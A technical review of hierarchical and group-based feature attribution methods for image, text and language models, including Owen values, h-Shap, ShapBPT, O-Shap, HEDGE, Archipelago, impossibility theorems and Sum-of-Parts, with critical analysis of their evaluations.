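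For a balanced tree with two-way splits, the number of model runs grows with the square of the number of features. A typical 224-by-224 input has 50,176 pixels and would still need more than a billion runs, so methods for images stop splitting well before they reach single pixels. The resulting scores are coarse but still complete, because splitting a region only redistributes its credit among its pixels.

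### Rectangular grids

SHAP, a widely used software package for explaining predictions, computes Owen values with its Partition Explainer, which accepts any tree with two-way splits and needs only the model's outputs. For images, the usual tree splits each rectangle in half across its longer side, stopping at single pixels or after a set number of model runs.

The documentation gives a reason besides speed for using groups. A group's total depends only on runs in which the group is entirely present or entirely absent. If the tree keeps strongly correlated features together, their total doesn't depend on how the model reacts when half of them are removed, which might produce an input unlike anything in the training data. A rectangular grid keeps such features together only by chance, since its first cut may go through a face.

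Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2021), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, use a grid of quadrants in their method, h-Shap:

1. Divide the image into four quadrants and compute their Shapley values exactly, which takes 2⁴ = 16 runs of the model.
2. Drop every quadrant whose value does not exceed a threshold.
3. Divide each remaining quadrant in the same way, with the baseline in place of the rest of the image.
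4. Stop at a chosen minimum size and give all the surviving regions the same score.

If k of an image's n pixels are relevant, this takes at most 16 × k × log₄ n runs. For a 1,024-by-1,024 image with one relevant pixel, that is at most 160 runs.

h-Shap assumes that a part of the image is positive exactly when it contains at least one positive feature. A blood smear, for example, counts as infected if a single cell is infected. If k cells are infected, each has a Shapley value of 1/k, which h-Shap finds exactly. Owen values on the same grid would depend on where the cells are. If one quadrant contained one infected cell and another contained three, the lone cell would get ½ and the other three would share the remaining ½, instead of each cell getting ¼. h-Shap avoids this because it uses the tree only to find the cells and then scores them equally.

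Teneggi and colleagues tested h-Shap on three tasks where they knew which objects determined the label: crosses among other coloured shapes, malaria parasites in blood smears, and green traffic lights in street scenes. The classifiers were over 99% accurate on the first two tasks and about 95% accurate on the third. h-Shap located the objects more accurately than the other Shapley-based methods, including the Partition Explainer, and ran 10 to 100 times faster. The test with crosses is the most convincing because the shapes appeared at random positions, so the classifier could hardly have reached such high accuracy without using the crosses.

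The assumption fails when the regions become smaller than the object. On the blood smears, h-Shap's maps broke down with patches of 5 by 5 pixels, because the network could not recognise a cell from such a small piece. The pieces of an object often affect the prediction only in combination, which is also when Owen values depend on the tree.

### Regions that follow the image

ShapBPT replaces the grid with a binary partition tree, a structure originally developed for image coding. It starts from single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest distance

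d = (colour range)² × area × √perimeter

All three quantities describe the merged region. The squared colour range is summed over the colour channels, and the area term stops one region from absorbing everything else. Large regions of uniform colour, such as a clear sky, therefore form early and are not split until late. Building this tree does not involve the network.

ShapBPT then scores regions from the top down, at each step splitting the region with the highest total score. Each split takes two new runs of the network, one for each part. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix instead orders regions by a weight that halves at every split, so it would go through the tree level by level.

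Splitting a region takes two runs for each context, meaning each set of other regions that can be present with it. Deeper regions have more contexts, so the number of runs rises quickly. Splitting a whole image into 8 regions at the same depth takes 42 runs across all contexts, and splitting it into 32 takes 682. Rashid and colleagues therefore want a tree that isolates the relevant object in as few cuts as possible.

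Because ShapBPT splits the highest-scoring region first, it can miss regions whose parts cancel out. If one part of a region adds 3 to the output and another subtracts 3, the region's total is 0 and ShapBPT may never split it. The heat map would then show the whole region as irrelevant.

Rashid and colleagues compared ShapBPT with the Partition Explainer's rectangular tree at 100, 500 and 1,000 runs per image. Their seven experiments covered a convolutional classifier, two vision transformers, an object detector, a network for facial attributes, a system that finds defects in hazelnuts, and an artificial model. They measured how the output changed as they added or removed the highest-scoring pixels, and how well those pixels overlapped with the object's true outline.

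Averaged over all the experiments, ShapBPT did better than the rectangular tree, and it beat most of the other methods with only 100 runs. But on 574 photographs classified by ResNet50, the rectangular tree did slightly better when pixels were added, and Grad-CAM, a fast gradient-based method, had a similar overlap with the objects.

The comparison is clearest on the artificial model, whose output is the fraction of the object's pixels that are present. The correct score is therefore the same for every pixel in the object and 0 for every other pixel. ShapBPT came closer to the object's outline than the rectangular tree did with the same number of runs, and the rectangular tree needed many more runs to do equally well.

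This is good evidence that colour-based regions find object outlines faster. But the artificial model has no interactions, so every tree would eventually give the same scores, and the experiment cannot show whether the tree distorts them. For the real networks, good overlap with the outline is evidence only of plausibility, since a classifier might recognise a bird from its beak or from the branch it sits on.

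In a smaller experiment on 100 photographs, removing the perimeter term from the merging rule reduced the best overlap with the object by 3.8%, and removing the colour term reduced it by 24.4%. The classifier and the number of runs per image (100) were the same for every tree, so the choice of tree alone caused these differences.

Rashid and colleagues also asked 20 graduate students to rank four heat maps for each of four photographs by how well they helped explain the prediction.

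| Method | Ranked first | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| Partition Explainer, rectangular tree | 6% | 3.24 |

ShapBPT's lead over the rectangular tree is statistically significant at the 5% level (p < 0.001), but its leads over Grad-CAM (p = 0.079) and LIME (p = 0.092) are not. The students said they liked the crisp maps with little noise. A tree built from the image's edges produces crisp maps whatever the network does, so this preference is weak evidence of faithfulness.

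### A consistency condition between levels

O-Shap adds a requirement that the tree should meet before Owen values are computed on it. Zhou and colleagues call it the positive T-property and take it from research on image segmentation. If the model assigns a region to a category, it must assign every larger region in the tree that contains that region to the same category. For example, if the model classifies a region as a dog because it shows a dog's face, it must also classify the larger regions containing it as a dog.

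Zhou and colleagues say that two common segmentations violate this condition. The first is the rectangular grid, because a larger rectangle may add enough background clutter to change the model's answer. The second is SLIC, a standard method for making superpixels from colour and position, though they give no argument for this claim.

The argument applies to much more than grids. Every tree ends with the whole image, so if the network classifies a patch alone as a dog but not the whole image, no tree containing that patch can satisfy the condition. In text, the invented model scores "very good" as positive and "not very good" as negative, so any tree containing both phrases violates the condition. The condition therefore excludes the reversals that hierarchical explanations were designed to show.

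O-Shap builds its tree by first finding edges in the image and treating the areas they enclose as the smallest regions. It then merges neighbouring regions with similar scores, where a region's score is the network's output with everything else masked. Unlike ShapBPT's tree, this tree depends on the network. But similar scores don't show that regions interact. Two patches might each score 0 alone because the output depends on having both, or because both are irrelevant sky.

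The proof that this tree satisfies the condition relies on an unjustified assumption that a merged region scores about the average of its parts. Suppose two patches each score 1 alone but 0 together because they cancel out. O-Shap would readily merge them because their individual scores are identical, but the merged region would violate the condition.

The case for preferring Owen values to Shapley values on images is also weaker than Zhou and colleagues suggest. They argue that Shapley values give almost no credit to pixels whose neighbours can replace them, but this is true of occlusion, not of Shapley values. If either of two pixels is enough for an output of 1, each has a Shapley value of ½ and an Owen value of ½, whatever the tree.

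For the main comparison, they explained a ResNet50 classifier's predictions on ImageNet photographs with known object outlines.

| Measure | O-Shap | SHAP | h-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the object (mIoU) | 0.338 | 0.278 | 0.225 |
| Concentration on the object (EBPG) | 0.569 | 0.566 | 0.478 |
| Match with the object's bounding box | 0.471 | 0.615 | 0.494 |
| F1 score | 0.417 | 0.402 | 0.411 |
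| Seconds per image | 2.52 | 3.65 | 0.48 |

O-Shap overlapped best with the objects, but SHAP without a tree matched the bounding boxes much better, and the two methods were almost equal on concentration. These results don't establish that the T-property helps. Testing that requires comparing Owen values computed on O-Shap's tree, a rectangular tree and a SLIC tree. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison only with example heat maps, judged by eye.

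O-Shap was faster than SHAP at every image size tested, but its lead shrank as the images grew. Between images of 32 by 32 and 256 by 256 pixels, SHAP's time rose from 1.64 to 4.19 seconds, while O-Shap's rose tenfold, from 0.32 to 3.19. These timings contradict the paper's conclusion that O-Shap scales better to large images because SHAP's running time grows exponentially. SHAP's times also show that it was using an approximation, since exact Shapley values for even 1,024 pixels would be impossible to compute.

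### A tree the network did not choose

Two people who divide the same image into different trees of regions can get different scores for the same pixel, even with the same network. The trees may be unrelated to how the network works, so a user could mistake an effect of the tree for an effect of the network.

How serious this is depends on interactions among three or more features. Image networks probably have many such interactions, because it usually takes many pixels to make an object recognisable. In an extreme case, a network might output 1 if 100 particular pixels are all present and 0 otherwise. Each of these pixels has a Shapley value of 0.01. If the first cut puts one of them in the left half and 99 in the right, the lone pixel gets an Owen value of 0.5, and the others share the remaining 0.5. Real networks tolerate a missing pixel, but a similar distortion could occur whenever a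 cut separates a small but necessary piece from the rest of an object.

Regions that follow an object's outline keep such cuts away from the top of the tree, which is a better argument for ShapBPT's tree than the students' preference, but they do not prevent the distortion within the object. If the prediction requires both a dog's ear and the rest of its head, the cut between them gives the ear half the credit. Weighting groups by size, as the alternatives to the Owen value do, would not change the lone pixel's credit either, because the two halves of the image have the same number of pixels and each would still get 0.5.

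One defence is to treat Owen values as approximations of Shapley values, as Rashid and colleagues do. The error then has to be measured, and tests on the artificial model without interactions can't show how large it is. A better test would use a real network and divide images into about 15 superpixels, few enough to compute exact Shapley values and compare them with the Owen values.

The other defence is that the tree is part of the question being asked, as the baseline is. Someone who wants to know how much a face contributed, and how that credit divides within the face, has a reason to group its pixels. Shapley values without a tree also involve a choice, since they rely heavily on images with scattered missing pixels, which networks rarely see in training. The grouping can also come from the data. *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning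 model explanations* (2021) studies how grouping related features affects the stability of explanations and extends the approach to nested groups. This defence works for groups that a user can justify, but it is hard to apply to a rectangular grid, because the grid does not depend on the image's content.

SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* shows how freely users can choose a hierarchy. It explains a house-price model made of decision trees, using a flat list of eight features, an automatic clustering and two hand-made hierarchies. Average occupancy is grouped with the characteristics of the house in one hand-made hierarchy and under "Activity", with income and population, in the other. Both groupings are reasonable, so a score that differs greatly between them deserves little trust.

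Averaging over several trees can reduce the dependence on the choice of tree. In the three-feature example, averaging the Owen values over all three ways to pair two features gives each feature ⅓ again. Teneggi and colleagues similarly suggest shifting the h-Shap grid several times and averaging the maps, so that no object always falls across a boundary. But averaging multiplies the number of model runs by the number of trees, which offsets some of the reduction in computation that made a tree attractive.

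## What tests and theorems say about faithfulness

Most papers on hierarchical explanation report that their new method beat older ones, and some of their results seem to contradict one another. Singh and colleagues found that graduate students trusted ACD's explanations of film reviews more than those of three other methods. Jin and colleagues then found that ACD's phrase scores for an LSTM correlated with human ratings at only 0.186, the lowest of eight methods. When Chen and colleagues, who devised HEDGE, asked people to guess an LSTM's predictions from the top-scoring word or phrase, ACD came seventh of eight.

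All three results can be right, because the studies measured different things. The students judged whole displays, the guessing test used one phrase per review, and the phrase correlation covered every phrase a parser found, so it didn't test ACD's trees. The studies may also have used different scoring rules. Singh and colleagues saw little difference between ACD's rule and the 2018 rule on small networks, but Jin and colleagues got 0.186 with ACD and 0.473 with contextual decomposition on the same LSTM. They define ACD's rule as β′ = σ(β) for activation functions in general. This suits a ReLU, which turns an input of 0 into 0. A sigmoid turns 0 into 0.5, so a phrase that contributes nothing to an LSTM's gate would still be scored as half opening it. If Jin and colleagues applied the rule to the gates, this could explain much of the low figure.

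Even within one study, the method with the higher phrase correlation may not be the one people trust more. On BERT, GradSHAP's phrase scores matched human ratings much better than ACD's did. But SOC's lead in the trust ranking was statistically stronger over GradSHAP than over ACD, which suggests that people trusted ACD at least as much as GradSHAP.

### One idea with three names

Direct Feed, HEDGE and Archipelago all score a group of words by running the model on that group alone. Direct Feed uses the model's output as it is. HEDGE subtracts the output for the strongest other class, and Archipelago subtracts the output for a blank text, which is the same for every group in a sentence. With two classes, HEDGE's score is tanh(d/2), where d is the difference between the two classes' logits for the isolated group, so the score increases with d. If all three methods used d and blanked out the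 other words in the same way, they would rank the groups in a sentence identically.

Their published results look nothing alike. On BERT, Direct Feed's phrase correlation was 0.489, and Archipelago's was 0.836. One reason is that Tsang and colleagues counted only the top and bottom 10% of each method's scores. Leaving out the middle makes the scores more spread out, while the ratings scatter around the trend as much as before, so the correlation rises. If the scores follow a bell curve and the ratings rise with them in a straight line, a correlation of r becomes

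r′ = r s / √(1 − r² + r² s²)

where s² is the factor by which the selection increases the variance of the scores, about 3.25 for the outer 10% at each end. The table applies this rough formula to the figures from Jin and colleagues.

| Method | All phrases | Estimate for the outer 10% | Reported for the outer 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.408 | 0.63 | 0.639 |
| SCD | 0.602 | 0.81 | 0.742 |
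| SOC | 0.663 | 0.85 | 0.794 |
| Group alone (Direct Feed, then Archipelago) | 0.489 | 0.71 | 0.836 |

For SOC, the selection is more than enough to explain the rise from 0.663 to 0.794. For groups scored alone, it would raise Direct Feed's 0.489 to about 0.71, which leaves 0.13 of the gap to Archipelago's 0.836 unexplained. Removing the selection from Archipelago's score instead would lower it to about 0.65 over all phrases, which leaves 0.16 unexplained. By this estimate, the selection accounts for 0.19 to 0.22 of the total gap of 0.35.

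The rest of the gap could come from masking or training. Jin and colleagues blocked BERT's attention to every word outside the phrase, whereas Tsang and colleagues replaced each of those words with an underscore, so BERT still received a text of normal length. Jin and colleagues also kept the rated phrases out of their training data, and a model trained on such phrases would handle fragments better. The gap is much wider for single words, with a correlation of 0.201 for Direct Feed and 0.809 for Archipelago. Selection would raise the lower figure only to about 0.35, so masking and training must matter far more than selection does for single words. An experiment that changed only the masking could separate their effects.

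These estimates depend on what Tsang and colleagues mean when they report similar performance at other cut-offs. If they mean that the order of the methods stays the same, the estimates hold. If they mean that the correlations themselves barely change, selection explains less and the differences between the models explain more.

### What each test rewards

A lookup table of the human ratings would have a perfect phrase correlation for any network, including one with random weights. The measure therefore can't distinguish a method that describes the network accurately from one that only reflects what words mean. Tsang and colleagues used an equivalent test for photographs, which checks whether high-scoring segments belong to the object the network predicted. Archipelago scored 0.919, integrated gradients 0.786 and occlusion 0.705, where 0.5 is chance. A faithful method would fail this test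 on a network that recognised boats by the water around them.

The same problem affects how researchers read examples. Chen and colleagues compared HEDGE and ACD on a negative review containing the words "bravura exercise in emptiness", which an LSTM had classified as positive. HEDGE scored "bravura" as positive and "emptiness" as negative. ACD did the reverse, which Chen and colleagues count as an error. But the LSTM misclassified the review, so it may have treated these words unusually too, and their ordinary meanings can't show which explanation was faithful. Tsang and colleagues also explained a network that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and the highlighted areas tended to cover the large blood vessels near the heart. The explanation could be wrong, or the network could really be using a shortcut, and a plausibility test would penalise the explanation in both cases.

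Having annotators guess the model's prediction seems closer to a test of faithfulness, but in the HEDGE study they could also read the review. An annotator who ignored the explanation and judged the review's sentiment correctly would have matched the network whenever the network was right.

| Network | Accuracy | Guesses that matched, with HEDGE |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 87% | 89% |
| Convolutional network | 90% | 84% |
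| BERT | 97% | 75% |

HEDGE's explanations beat this simple strategy only for the LSTM, and only by two points. Chen and colleagues suggest that the falling match may reflect a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. It's also possible that a phrase of at most five words often misled people who would have guessed correctly from the review alone.

Deletion tests measure the network's behaviour, but the result depends on how the words are removed. For BERT on SST, leave-one-out ranked second of seven methods when Chen and colleagues deleted the top 20% of words and measured the fall in probability, but sixth when they replaced those words with padding and measured the fall in log probability. The change of scale may explain part of the difference. In both versions, the network receives text unlike its training data, so its output may fall because the text is unfamiliar rather than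 because evidence was removed. Most of these tests also rank single words, so they provide little evidence about the groups in a tree.

Functions with known interactions avoid both problems. Tsang and colleagues ran such a test on functions of 40 features. Neural Interaction Detection, which detects interactions from a trained network's weights, had an AUC of 0.94 on products of pairs but between 0.48 and 0.56 on the three functions with switches. However, the test's designer chooses the interactions, and the switches suited Archipelago. Nobody knows how often trained networks contain anything similar. The addition and subtraction tasks by Arras and colleagues are a useful compromise because they combine trained networks with known answers, but those networks had only one hidden unit.

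### Explaining networks that learned nothing

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) generated strings of 20 tokens, such as random sequences of full stops and commas, and gave each string a random label. They then trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on 8,000 strings at a time. The networks did no better than chance on new strings, so no token position should matter more than any other.

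Six attribution methods gave their top score to tokens in some positions more often than in others. Kamp and colleagues recorded the position of each method's top-scoring token and measured how far the distribution of positions was from even, on a scale from 0 to 1. For BERT on full stops and commas, the distance was 0.53 for the plain gradient, 0.26 for SHAP's Partition Explainer, 0.23 for LIME and 0.11 for integrated gradients. The Partition Explainer, the only one of these methods that uses a tree, also showed this bias.

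Kamp and colleagues then checked whether two common faithfulness measures detected the problem. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the correct label's probability when the top-scoring tokens are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only those tokens remain. On strings of punctuation marks, both stayed between −0.07 and 0.01 for every method, so neither measure distinguished the plain gradient from the others. Removing tokens can hardly change the output of a network that has learned nothing from them. A near-zero result is therefore no evidence that the explanation is sound, because the network may be ignoring its input.

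The bias also appeared in networks that had learned their task. Kamp and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise statements about causes, with F1 scores above 0.98. Each text contained three sentences, which they tested in all six orders. For ModernBERT on texts with causal statements, the distance from an even spread was 0.11 for the Partition Explainer and 0.01 for LIME. The network may rely more on some positions, in which case LIME's nearly even spread fails to show it.

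They also found that the method that differed most from the others was usually the most biased, and they suggest that outliers are less reliable. For position bias, this held in all six combinations of network and artificial dataset. The pattern is partly arithmetic, because if most methods are close to an even spread, any method far from an even spread will also be far from those methods.

### A limit on complete and linear scores

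Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that attribution scores cannot be used to reliably answer some questions about how small changes to an input would affect a model's output. For example, a loan applicant might ask whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the model's score.

The theorem covers methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, such as Shapley values and integrated gradients. The paper uses "linearity" to mean that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. The baseline can be a single input or a distribution of inputs, such as the training data.

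The setting must also meet three conditions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around its actual value. The baseline must put some weight outside the range that the question covers. The model class must include functions that behave as specified within that range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this last condition.

Now suppose a user looks at the scores and decides whether the output rises or falls with the feature. Call the user's worst-case chance of being right specificity when it rises and sensitivity when it falls. The theorem states that

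specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin already gives ½ for both, so no rule for reading the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

Two models with a single feature t, whose baseline is 0 and actual value is 1, show why. Model A is f(t) = t. Model B is f(t) = 1.5t up to t = 0.8 and f(t) = 2 − t after that. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual value, so completeness requires a score of 1 for both. But near t = 1, model A's output rises as t increases, while model B's falls. The proof constructs similar pairs for any two local behaviours and any score, and linearity extends the construction to many features.

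This is a worst-case result, and attribution methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad (an average of nearby gradients) and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

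They recommend asking the model directly. To detect whether a feature changes the output by at least ε within a distance δ, one can run the model at n random points in that range. If L is the steepest possible slope, the chance of detecting a real effect is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give a 92% chance of success. The number of runs needed rises steeply when several features change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to get a chance above 90%.

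### Which trees the theorem covers

The theorem concerns scores for single features, so its consequences for trees have to be inferred. Owen values on a fixed tree are complete and linear, so the theorem applies to them directly. Adding them up into scores for regions doesn't help, because the sums contain no new information. The experiments are probably relevant here too, because for images Bilodeau and colleagues used a SHAP option that masks whole groups of pixels, as the Partition Explainer does.

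The impossibility theorem doesn't apply to contextual decomposition, SOC, HEDGE or Archipelago, because their scores for single features need not sum to the prediction. But that doesn't make them reliable. Occlusion, HEDGE and Archipelago run the one-feature models only at t = 0 and t = 1, where A and B agree, so they too give both models the same score. The proof's other examples are sums of single-feature functions, and on such models occlusion and Archipelago give the same scores as a complete and linear method. Contextual decomposition uses the network's internal values, so it might distinguish A from B, but this isn't guaranteed.

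These trees can still serve their intended purpose. A score for "very good" on its own measures exactly how the model responds to those two words with blanks elsewhere. It doesn't show what would happen if "good" became "fine", which a user can find out by running the model on the changed sentence.

### Sums of features and sums of groups

A different kind of theorem bears directly on the case for groups. You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, ask how well a sum of scores can reproduce the effect of adding or removing any set of features S. They define two errors:

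insertion error = | f(S) − f(∅) − Σ scores of groups entirely inside S |

deletion error = | f(all) − f(all except S) − Σ scores of groups with a member in S |

Each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent. The first test function is the product x₁x₂…x_d. With two features, removing either one or both lowers the output from 1 to 0. Each feature's score should therefore be 1, but the two scores should also sum to 1, which is impossible. Individual scores have a total error of at least 1, whereas a single group containing both features, with a score of 1, has no error.

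The second function has two products that share some features. The features form three equal sets A, B and C, and

f = (product of all features in A and B) + (product of all features in B and C)

You and colleagues prove lower bounds on the total error of single-feature scores, summed over every possible S. They computed these bounds for 2 to 20 features and fitted curves to the results:

- deletion error for one product: −1.030 + e^(−1.171 + 0.665d)
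- insertion error for two products: 4.778 + e^(1.332 + 0.198d)

They offer the exponential growth beyond 20 features as a conjecture. It's also less alarming than it looks, because the number of sets S doubles with every added feature, and the average error per deletion falls. For one product of 20 features, the first curve gives a total error of about 185,000 over 1,048,576 deletions, an average of 0.18, compared with 0.23 for ten features.

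Insertion error is even easier to keep low. For the two-product function with 18 features, scoring every feature zero gives a total error of only 128 over 262,144 insertions, because f is zero for nearly every set. An uninformative explanation can therefore have a low average error. Errors on individual deletions can also be large when the total is low. Giving each of 20 multiplied features a score of 0.1 keeps the total deletion error close to the fitted curve, but removing any single feature lowers the output by 1, ten times its score.

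You et al. also prove that grouping features can remove the error completely. For a polynomial whose terms involve m different sets of features, m groups are enough, one for each set. They call features that appear in the same product "correlated". In this report's terms, such features interact, which they can do without being correlated in the data.

### What a tree can and cannot hold

The zero-error result allows groups to overlap, but groups in a tree must be nested or separate. In the two-product function, one group contains A and B and the other contains B and C, so no tree can include both. So on this function, single-feature scores fail, a suitable set of groups succeeds, and a tree of nested groups does better than the scores but worse than that set.

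The invented model of "not very good" shows the same thing on a small scale. Its formula was −n + 2g + vg − 3ng, where n, v and g stand for "not", "very" and "good". The table gives each arrangement's lowest possible total insertion error over all eight subsets of the words. For the trees, a merged group contributes its interaction rather than its displayed score.

| Groups | Lowest total insertion error |
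|---|---|
| Three single words | 6 |
| Tree that joins "not" and "very" first | 4 |
| Tree that joins "very" and "good" first | 3 |
| Tree that joins "not" and "good" first | 1 |
| "not", "good", "very good" and "not … good" | 0 |

Every tree does better than single-word scores, and the choice of tree matters almost as much as having one. The best tree joins the strongest interacting pair, as Archipelago and HE would. Only the explanation in the last row reproduces every subset, and its groups "very good" and "not … good" share a word, so they can't both fit in one tree. Zero insertion error requires a group for every set of features with a non-zero interaction, so a tree can achieve it only if the interacting sets are nested. This result supports listing the strongest interactions beside a tree, though this makes the explanation longer.

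### A model built from learned groups

You et al. used the theorems to motivate a classifier, also called Sum-of-Parts. An attention module selects up to 20 groups, each containing 20% of the image patches or words. A fixed pretrained network makes a prediction from each group alone. A second module gives the groups weights, many of them zero, and the classifier outputs the weighted sum of the predictions.

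They tested it on ImageNet photographs, the MultiRC reading task, and simulated maps of matter in the universe, from which a network estimates two cosmological constants. They compared it with FRESH, which predicts from a single selected subset of the input, and with classifiers that saw only the 20% of features that an attribution method ranked highest.

| Model | ImageNet error | MultiRC error | Squared error on maps |
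|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, full input | 9.7% | 31.8% | 0.009 |
| Sum-of-Parts | 26.7% | 36.6% | 0.025 |
| Top features from SHAP | 30.6% | 45.5% | 0.028 |
| Top features from LIME | 32.7% | 47.5% | 0.049 |
| Top features from Archipelago | 52.6% | 51.5% | 0.069 |
| FRESH | 53.7% | 38.6% | – |

Sum-of-Parts had the lowest error of the self-explaining models on all three tasks, though it tied on MultiRC with RISE, a method based on random masks. Its lead is partly due to an unequal comparison. The classifiers built from attribution methods used one group of features, while Sum-of-Parts could combine up to 20, and its ImageNet error rose by six percentage points when it used two groups instead of five. Even with this advantage, its ImageNet error was almost three times that of the original network.

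It also explains its own predictions, not those of the original network. The weighted sum is exact, but the explanation doesn't show how the network turns each group into a prediction. You et al. tested one way the groups could mislead, which is that a group's shape might reveal the answer on its own. A second network that saw only the group outlines identified the ImageNet class 0.1% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 13.4% for outlines from a gradient-based method.

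You et al. ran standard tests on ImageNet. When they added the top features first, Sum-of-Parts scored 0.930 and SHAP scored 0.878. When they removed the top features first, Sum-of-Parts scored 0.109, where lower is better, and the next best method scored 0.210. They warn that the removal test favours models that use few features, whether or not the models' explanations are faithful.

The learned groups matched object outlines better than those of any other method compared, with an overlap of 0.630 against 0.511 for the next best. They were also slightly more informative about errors. When the model was right, 64.9% of the content of its groups belonged to objects, compared with 57.3% when it was wrong. These results make learned groups a promising alternative for someone who can accept a less accurate model, but the groups offer little help with explaining a network already in use.

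### Correlated features and retrained models

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a limit that arises when features carry nearly the same information. They consider rankings of features by their overall importance to a model, such as the average size of their SHAP values over a dataset. No ranking method can have all three of these properties:

- It is faithful, meaning that the ranking reflects the model.
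- It is stable, meaning that the ranking survives retraining.
- It is complete, meaning that it ranks every pair of features without ties. This differs from completeness as a property of sums.

Suppose income and debt ratio are closely correlated in a lender's data. One training run can produce a model that relies more on income, and another can produce an equally good model that relies more on debt ratio. A stable ranking must be the same for both models. If it ranks either feature first, it is unfaithful to one of the models, and if it ranks the features equally, it is incomplete. The proof requires only that training can produce both kinds of model.

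The size of the problem depends on the type of model. For gradient-boosted decision trees, which add many small trees in sequence, Caraker and colleagues derive a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the scores of two interchangeable features with correlation ρ. At ρ = 0.8, one feature gets about 2.8 times as much credit as the other. In random forests, which train their trees independently, the scores converge as the number of trees grows. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and accepting ties between interchangeable features.

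The theorem doesn't rule out a faithful tree for one prediction of one network, because it compares different networks. It also suggests, though this is an inference, that grouping correlated features could make scores more stable across retraining. If income scores 0.7 and the debt ratio 0.1 in one model, and the scores are swapped after retraining, an additive method gives the group 0.8 both times. This works only if the tree joins the correlated features early. Methods that merge by interaction may not, since two features can be highly correlated in the data without interacting in the model.

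### Four kinds of consistency

Consistency across levels is easy to achieve, because any tree has it if the interaction at each merge is defined as whatever the parts leave unexplained. A more demanding test would use a tree's scores to predict the model's output for combinations that the tree doesn't display, such as "not good" in a tree that joins "very" and "good" first. The insertion error measures how far off such predictions are. The closest evidence from a trained sentiment model is MAHE's example, where adding two interactions made the explanation match the model much better near one sentence.

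A method's design often determines whether it scores a phrase consistently across contexts. HEDGE gives a phrase the same score in every sentence if the predicted class is the same, and SOC comes close to this. Archipelago keeps blanks in place of the missing words, so a phrase's score can still vary with its position and the length of the sentence. The test on reordered causal texts offers some evidence that position matters in practice, but it covered only word scores. None of this shows whether the network itself treats a phrase the same way in different sentences. The tree projections of Murty and colleagues address this more directly by comparing a phrase's internal vector with and without its context.

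Most of the evidence suggests that different methods give inconsistent results. Even the same formula, applied to single words on BERT, had a correlation of 0.201 in one study and 0.809 in another. Agreement between methods would also be weak evidence of faithfulness, because related methods share faults. For example, if a network responds oddly to fragments, Direct Feed, HEDGE and Archipelago could agree closely and all misrepresent how it processes whole sentences.

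Consistency under small changes of the input has the least evidence. In the main experiment, with altered digits, ACD's trees were much more stable than trees built from occlusion scores. The results of Kamp and colleagues and of Caraker and colleagues concern retraining, which changes the network rather than the input. A faithful explanation should change if the new network works differently, so instability after retraining isn't necessarily a fault.

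Keeping explanations stable under small changes to the input can also make them less useful. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof that methods whose scores vary continuously with the input can give wrong advice near a decision boundary, where the direction that improves the outcome reverses. A tree for an input near such a boundary may have to change abruptly to stay faithful.

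## Group scores for large language models, from 2024

Large language models write text instead of choosing between a few classes, which makes the earlier methods hard to apply. A classifier has one logit to explain, but a written answer consists of many tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own probability. Prompts are also much longer than film reviews. In one experiment on HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the average prompt had 1,249 tokens. A tree that merges two pieces at a time would have 2,497 entries. To build it, HE, the method that can merge distant words, would need to run the model about 4.7 million times, and the model may have tens of billions of parameters.

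To get a single number from a written answer, most methods keep the original answer and measure how likely the model would be to write it after a change to the prompt. If x is the prompt and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the answer, this number is

log p(y | x) = Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

One pass over the prompt and the original answer gives all the probabilities, so the model doesn't have to write anything new. Some commercial services return only text, however, so a method has to request a new answer for each altered prompt and measure how similar it is to the original answer.

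### One method, three maps

Each token a language model generates becomes part of the input for the next one. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores therefore have no definite meaning until the user specifies the number being explained, what stays fixed, which output that number belongs to, how the model generates text, and which features can receive credit.

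Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", and a user applies integrated gradients to explain "noir". If every earlier token can receive credit, most of it goes to "Le chien est", which makes an adjective likely. If the French words stay fixed and only the prompt can receive credit, most of it goes to "black". Explaining the whole French sentence gives a third set of scores. All three sets are correct, but they differ in which output they explain or which tokens can receive credit.

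Nguyen measured the effect with integrated gradients on a model's short answers to 120 factual questions. When all tokens could receive credit, 29% went to the model's own earlier words, 25% to the question, 10% to general instructions and 36% to formatting tokens. Someone who wanted to know which part of the question mattered could easily conclude that the question hardly mattered. Restricting credit to the prompt also changed how the prompt's tokens ranked. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.63 and shared only about half of their top five tokens.

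Which output number is explained matters almost as much. Explaining the logit, the probability and the log probability of the same token gave rankings that correlated with each other at between 0.47 and 0.62. Probability and log probability always rise and fall together for a given token, but integrated gradients adds up their slopes along a path, and those slopes differ. Two studies that explain "the output" may therefore disagree even if they use the same model and method.

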